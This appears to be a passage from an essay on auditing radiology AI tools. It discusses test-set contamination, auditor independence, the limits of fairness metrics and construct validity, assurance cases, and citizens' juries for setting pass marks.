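Published test images let anyone repeat a check, but they also let a company prepare for it. At worst, the company trains its model on the test images and the score becomes meaningless. This can happen without the company intending to cheat. The training data for RAD-DINO, one of the X-ray networks in the privacy audits described earlier, included the Stanford collection that many researchers use for testing.

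A company can also raise its chance of passing by luck if it tries many versions of a tool on the test images, even if it never trains on them. Suppose each version has a true sensitivity of 80% and must find at least 88 of 100 diseased images to pass. A single version has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company tries ten versions and submits the best one, the chance that at least one passes rises to 23%, and with thirty versions it is 54%. These figures assume that the versions make unrelated mistakes. Versions of the same model tend to miss the same images, so the real advantage would be smaller.

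Keeping test images secret prevents companies from training their models on them. The American College of Radiology helped found the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists grade report-drafting models on embargoed data. A company can still take such a test repeatedly, so whoever holds the images should also limit the number of attempts and publish the failures.

If the test images are secret, outsiders can't repeat the test or inspect the labels. If the radiologists who made the reference standard missed disease in one group, nobody outside would find out. A reasonable compromise is for an independent body to hold the images and publish everything else, including the number of patients in each subgroup, how experts established the right answers, and a small sample of cases. A second auditor could repeat the test under supervision. The body could replace the images every year or two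 and release the old ones if patient privacy allows. Researchers could then look for labelling mistakes, and companies could study their systems' failures.

An auditor who suspects that a company has tuned its tool to a published test can compare the tool's score on that test with its score on new images from the same hospitals. A large drop would be good evidence of tuning, as long as the new patients are similar to those in the test.

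### Who pays the auditor?

In the EU, a manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment. The FDA also charges companies fees, but an applicant who dislikes its decision can't take the product to another US regulator. The freedom to choose is probably a bigger problem than the fees, since an auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness.

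Walston and colleagues looked for a related effect in published studies. Manufacturers' funding made no detectable difference to whether a study reported subgroup results (odds ratio 1.01). But the confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 1.92, so the odds of reporting them could have been about half as high in sponsored studies, or nearly twice as high. The comparison also covers only whether studies reported subgroup results, and sponsors might have more influence on what those results were. In 269 of the 545 studies, at least one author had a direct relationship with the manufacturer.

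Companies could keep paying for audits without choosing the auditor. For instance, they could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could randomly assign each product to a laboratory. Auditors would also have to publish their results whether or not the product passed.

### Too few auditors and too little money

Team-NB, an association of the notified bodies that carry out independent checks, warns that medical device assessors may need a new designation before they can assess products under the EU AI Act, and that the process may not start until early 2027. The designations and product assessments would then all have to be finished by the August 2028 deadline. The association expects bottlenecks, and adds that late technical standards will make each assessment more complicated. Its members would benefit from a longer timetable, but the order of these steps does limit the time available.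 A rushed notified body will find it easier to confirm that a company has a fairness procedure than to question its subgroup results.

Small hospitals have a similar problem. As calculated earlier, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% takes about 13,600 images from group B. If three radiologists each spent one minute on every image, labeling that group alone would take 680 hours. If 20 hospitals shared the work equally, each would spend 34 hours. Using archived images with confirmed diagnoses could reduce the work further.

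Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and for those that mainly serve poorer patients. The ACR's guideline allows a practice to get staff it lacks from a regional group or the vendor. The regional group is the better choice for testing, because if the vendor's staff run the acceptance test, the hospital will have the right paperwork but the company will again be checking its own product.

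## What is left of an ethical requirement when every test has been passed?

Passing every test can be good evidence that a tool meets an ethical requirement, but it can't prove it. The tests may not have measured what people care about, and some aspects of the tool's setting will not have been tested.

### The sceptical argument

Some critics doubt that any set of tests could settle an ethical question. Their argument runs as follows:

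1. Reasonable people disagree about what ethical terms such as "fair" mean.
2. Anyone who designs a measure has to pick one of those meanings.
3. A tool that passes has met the requirement in the chosen meaning only.
4. A certificate therefore shows that the tool satisfies one reading of "fair", and leaves open whether it is fair.

There is good evidence that people who share ethical principles disagree about what those principles require. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found that they converged on five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but diverged on what these mean and how to apply them. Mittelstadt (2019) calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts" because people interpret them through their own political and philosophical beliefs. He adds that agreement on a principle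 doesn't guarantee agreement on the rules derived from it. For example, two hospitals can both support fairness and still disagree about whether a five-point gap in sensitivity is acceptable.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that choosing how to measure a concept such as fairness involves deciding what that concept means. In the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending scores, one side wanted equal error rates and the other wanted equally reliable scores. Their disagreement was about values, though it looked like one about formulas. A tool usually can't satisfy both definitions, so someone has to choose between them.

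A check can rule out some unfair tools even though no check can prove that a tool is fair. People who define fairness differently still agree about many cases. Hardly anyone would defend a triage tool that found 85% of the disease in group A and none in group B. But failing a check is conclusive only if every reasonable definition of fairness requires what the check measures. A tool may fail a check on positive predictive value simply because the disease is rarer in one group.

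### Does the check measure the right thing?

An outsider could repeat a check perfectly and still be measuring the wrong thing. Social scientists have long had this problem with ideas such as intelligence and social class, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the idea behind it. It is separate from reliability, which is whether repeating the measurement gives the same result.

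Jacobs and Wallach give an example from US healthcare, where some health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. The aim is to find the people with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict future costs instead, and costs also depend on how easily people can get care. Researchers examined one model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. The model could still have passed any test of how well it predicted costs.

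Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies them to a check that compares a triage tool's sensitivity in two groups. The check is based on the idea that sick patients in both groups should be seen equally quickly.

| Aspect | Question | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A tool that clearly neglects group B should do badly |
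| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole idea? | Sensitivity leaves out people who never got an X-ray |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same idea? | Expert reviews of delayed cases should find the same hospitals unfair |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | The gap may reflect how severe the disease is in each group |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Larger gaps should go with larger differences in time to treatment |
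| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already have reason to believe about the idea? | Gaps should shrink when a hospital fixes a known cause of unequal delays |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure? | A company may make the tool worse for group A in order to pass |

An auditor can test some of these, for instance by checking whether hospitals with larger gaps in sensitivity also have larger gaps in time to treatment. If the two were unrelated, sensitivity would be a poor stand-in for prompt care. With 20 hospitals, though, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance. Jacobs and Wallach also stress that validity is always a matter of degree, so it can't have a simple pass mark.

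### What a test of the tool alone leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argue that fairness is a property of a whole social system, such as a court or a hospital, and that calling software "fair" on its own is a category error. Their main example is software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. A company might guarantee that its scores keep racial disparities below some limit, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the scores for some defendants and ignore them for others.

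A radiology triage tool can pass a test of equal sensitivity even when the hospital using it speeds up care for a larger share of one group's sick patients than another's. Suppose the tool has 90% sensitivity in both groups, but radiologists promptly open 95% of the correctly flagged X-rays from group A and only 80% of those from group B. The tool then speeds up care for 85.5% of group A's sick patients and 72% of group B's, a gap of 13.5 percentage points.

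"Category error" is probably too strong, because a tool that misses half the disease in one group will make almost any hospital less fair. Testing the tool by itself is therefore still worthwhile. But Selbst and colleagues are right that we can learn little about the hospital's fairness from a good result until someone also measures what the staff do with the output.

### Three tools that pass and still seem wrong

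Suppose a triage tool has the same error rates for every group, but only wealthy hospitals can afford it. A region has 1,000 sick patients in each of two groups, A and B, and 80% of those in group A go to hospitals with the tool, compared with 20% of those in group B. At 90% sensitivity, the tool flags 720 sick patients from group A and 180 from group B.

A wider check could count flags among all the region's sick patients, which gives 72% and 18%. That would expose the gap, but it isn't obvious who should fail the check, because the company doesn't control hospital budgets and no single hospital is responsible for the whole region. The check best suits a health service or insurer that buys for many hospitals. It should also set a minimum for each group, because the region could otherwise pass by switching the tool off everywhere. Even then, a poor hospital might gain more from a radiologist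 on the night shift than from software. Selbst and colleagues warn that people who start from a technology may never ask whether something else would work better. A check on how long urgent X-rays wait in every hospital, with or without AI, would leave that question open.

In the second case, a company trains a model on patients' scans without their consent, but with a strong privacy guarantee. The model passes every attack test because these tests detect only leaks. The guarantee also helps hide the misuse, since almost none of the patients could find out from the model that the company had used their scans.

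A check on where the data came from would close much of this gap. An auditor could pick 60 training scans at random, as in the traceability check, and ask for the patient's consent or another legal basis for using each one. But the records can't show whether patients understood what they were agreeing to and agreed freely. *Operationalising ethics in artificial intelligence for healthcare* (Solanki, Grundy and Hussain, 2022) explains that informed consent requires both, and notes that this may be impractical for data sets covering millions of people.

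It is also unclear what should happen when a system fails a check. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) hold in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* that using a system can't be ethically acceptable if its development was unethical. Someone could reply that withdrawing an accurate tool would harm today's patients without undoing the wrong to earlier ones. A fine or payment to the earlier patients might be a better remedy in some cases, but it would have to be large enough that companies couldn't treat it as the price of the data.

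The third tool has a complete model card and full logs, and clinicians understand both. But nobody tells patients that software helps decide how long they wait. This is the easiest gap to close. An auditor could ask 100 randomly chosen patients whether a computer helped set the order of the queue, and require at least 80 to know that it did, so a hospital couldn't pass by relying on a poster nobody reads.

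Checking that patients were notified would not settle what else they are owed. Solanki and colleagues say that how much to tell patients about an algorithm "remains contested". ICT&health's *AI reads prostate MRIs to support biopsy decisions* describes interviews with 18 men diagnosed with prostate cancer, who accepted AI support only if an experienced doctor confirmed and explained the results. A hospital could pass the notice check without offering that. It would also have to decide whether patients can refuse the AI. Refusal is fairly simple to allow for triage, since a radiologist can read those patients' X-rays in the usual order.

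Each new check brings in another disputed term, such as "access" or "consent", and nobody can prove the list of checks is complete. But the disputes get smaller. People can agree much more easily on whether a poster counts as notice than on whether a tool is "transparent".

### What can be said for imperfect measures

Medicine already relies on many subjective judgments. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how the tissue looks under a microscope, and doctors use the grade to help choose a treatment. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes this grading as inherently subjective. Even expert panels don't always agree, because more than one grade can be reasonable. Hospitals still use the grades, and they manage disagreement with meetings about difficult cases and outside quality checks.

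Mittelstadt would reply that medicine has advantages that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licence, whereas AI companies answer mainly to their shareholders. But he was writing about AI in general. Imaging tools have to satisfy device regulators, and the radiologists who use them owe duties to patients, so the comparison with medicine is fairer for these tools than for hiring software. It is weakest for decisions that only the company sees, such as which test results to leave out.

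A second defence of measures is that they make value choices easier to challenge. Patients in group B can object to a rule that lets the tool miss 5% more of their disease, but a promise to "minimise bias" gives them nothing specific to object to. Jacobs and Wallach partly disagree, because they think mathematics can hide such choices from the people they affect. Whether people can see the choice probably depends on how the measure is published. Most patients will understand "up to five more missed cases in every 100" but not "equalised odds within 0.05".

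The strongest defence is that companies can ignore an unmeasured principle without consequence. Mittelstadt himself says that developers lose nothing by signing up to a vague code and can improve their reputation. He cites a review which found that ethics codes have no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforce them and build them into their culture. Similarly, the review *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* found that the average study discussed two of the World Health Organization's six principles in depth, both before and after the organisation published them in 2021. In the 44 studies that developed a particular application, researchers acknowledged ethical principles but rarely put them into practice.

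Measuring only some principles can also lead people to neglect the others. Selbst and colleagues warn that new tools can lead people to favour what they can count. A hospital that reports its sensitivity gap every month may stop asking about consent. This risk is a reason to keep a written list of the requirements nobody has managed to test, with a named person responsible for each.

### Arguing from evidence to an ethical claim

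An assurance case is one way to keep the tested and untested parts of an ethical requirement together. It is a written argument that a system has some property, usually safety, in a particular setting. The writer divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, along with any assumptions and the reasoning that connects the steps. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire. NHS standards in England require a safety case for health IT systems.

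Porter and colleagues extend the method from safety to ethics. In their version, the main claim the writer has to support is that using a system is ethically acceptable, by which they mean that the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to use it. The writer has to set out the benefits, the risks and the limits on people's control over their own lives, and then argue that these are fairly distributed.

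For the invented hospital, the main claim could be: "It is acceptable to let the tool reorder the chest X-ray queue, provided that a radiologist reads every image within four hours." A short case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients wait less | Waiting times before and after the hospital switched the tool on | Radiologists ignore flags when they are busy |
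| Patients the tool misses come to no serious harm | Waiting times and outcomes for missed cases | Weekend waits exceed four hours |
| The tool works in both groups | The lower end of the interval for sensitivity is above 80% in each | A new panel finds disease in group B that the old labels missed |
| Radiologists still correct errors | Results from seeded cases | The correction rate falls over time |
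| The company obtained and protected the training scans properly | Consent or other legal records for a random sample, and privacy attacks | Records are missing, or an attack succeeds |
| Patients know about the tool | A survey of patients | Most did not know |

No test can show that these claims establish the main one. Suppose sick patients used to wait two hours on average. With the tool, those it flags wait 20 minutes and those it misses wait 130 minutes. At 90% sensitivity, the average wait for a sick patient falls to 31 minutes. Patients the tool misses wait ten minutes longer than before, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, so a patient would have little reason to reject the tool.

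Now suppose sensitivity is only 60% in group B. The average wait for a sick patient there is 64 minutes, compared with 31 in group A. Group B is much better off than it was without the tool, but the tool has created a gap between the groups. It fails the 80% minimum, yet someone could argue for using it while the company works on a better version. Whoever writes the assurance case has to openly defend either using the tool or withholding it, and group B's patients can then dispute that decision.

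Jia and colleagues prepared a safety case for software that looks for cancer in prostate biopsy slides at NHS hospitals. They mapped how pathologists would use the software, listed eight hazards, and rated how likely and how serious each was. Several hazards occurred in practice. On one slide, the software correctly reported cancer but circled healthy tissue instead of the tumour, which was 0.6 mm long. A second display, which fogs out tissue that the software does not flag as suspicious, left the tumour visible.

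The safety case covered risks that approval alone might miss. The FDA had approved the detection software for checking a diagnosis after the pathologist had made one, whereas the NHS hospitals let pathologists consult it while still reading the slides, which its UK approval allowed. But the ratings relied on the team's own judgement, and two of the seven authors worked for the company that makes the software. The NHS study's results have since been published, and its lead author, Clare Verrill, said they provide "vital evidence" that the NHS can introduce the technology safely, according to the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026). Verrill also co-wrote the safety case, so a review by outsiders would still be useful.

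Habli and colleagues support assurance cases but acknowledge that these can become a paperwork exercise, as an official review found after a British military Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. They also concede that there is little robust evidence that the method works. An assurance case isn't an auditable check, because two competent reviewers could disagree about whether its argument succeeds. It is most useful when it contains such checks and states in advance which results would make the hospital stop using the tool.

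### Who should choose the measures and pass marks?

At present the company usually makes these choices, though a regulator can object. Some of the choices are technical, such as how many images a test needs, and statisticians should make them. Others are about values. At the invented hospital, lowering the operating point from 0.10 to 0.05 would find about 38 more sick patients in 10,000 X-rays and add about 500 false alarms. Radiologists can explain what a false alarm involves, but they have no special authority on whether 13 of them are worth one earlier diagnosis. Selbst and colleagues say that settling a contested definition without a transparent process "violates democratic ideals".

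One way to involve the public is a citizens' jury, in which a small group chosen to resemble the population hears from experts, discusses a question and votes. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked 36 people in Manchester and Coventry to choose between three systems. The most accurate gave no explanation, and the least accurate gave a full one. For diagnosing strokes, 86% chose the most accurate system, as did 92% for matching kidneys to patients. Only 25% chose it for recruitment and 22% for criminal justice.

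This is useful evidence that the public may care less about explanations in medicine than many guidelines assume. But the organisers set the accuracy levels and told the jurors that getting explanations meant accepting lower accuracy. They also didn't ask the jurors whether patients should know that a hospital uses AI at all, so the result doesn't justify keeping that from patients.

An Australian jury considered AI for diagnosis more broadly. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 people spent 18 days on the question and agreed on 15 recommendations, each of which needed at least 24 votes. The first was for an independently governed national charter. Jurors also said in discussion that systems using AI should perform at least as well as humans do now, which could become a relative pass mark. The radiologists'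 professional body for Australia and New Zealand promised to consider the recommendations, according to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*. In Ireland, a jury of 24 called for strong legislation (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025).

Juries would be more helpful in setting pass marks if organisers gave them concrete choices, such as how many false alarms to accept for each extra case found. A regulator could then set a minimum pass mark for each type of tool, publish the jury's reasons alongside its own, and repeat the process every few years as tools improve.

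The Australian jurors may have been unusually interested in the subject, however, because the organisers invited 6,000 households and got only 109 eligible replies. A majority vote also protects small groups poorly. Only one of the 30 jurors was Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, in line with the group's share of the population, and the others could easily have outvoted that person on how much disease a tool may miss in Aboriginal patients. Porter and colleagues' standard, that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision, gives such patients more protection. A regulator could apply it by consulting each group that a tool serves less well and answering the group's objections in public before setting the pass mark.
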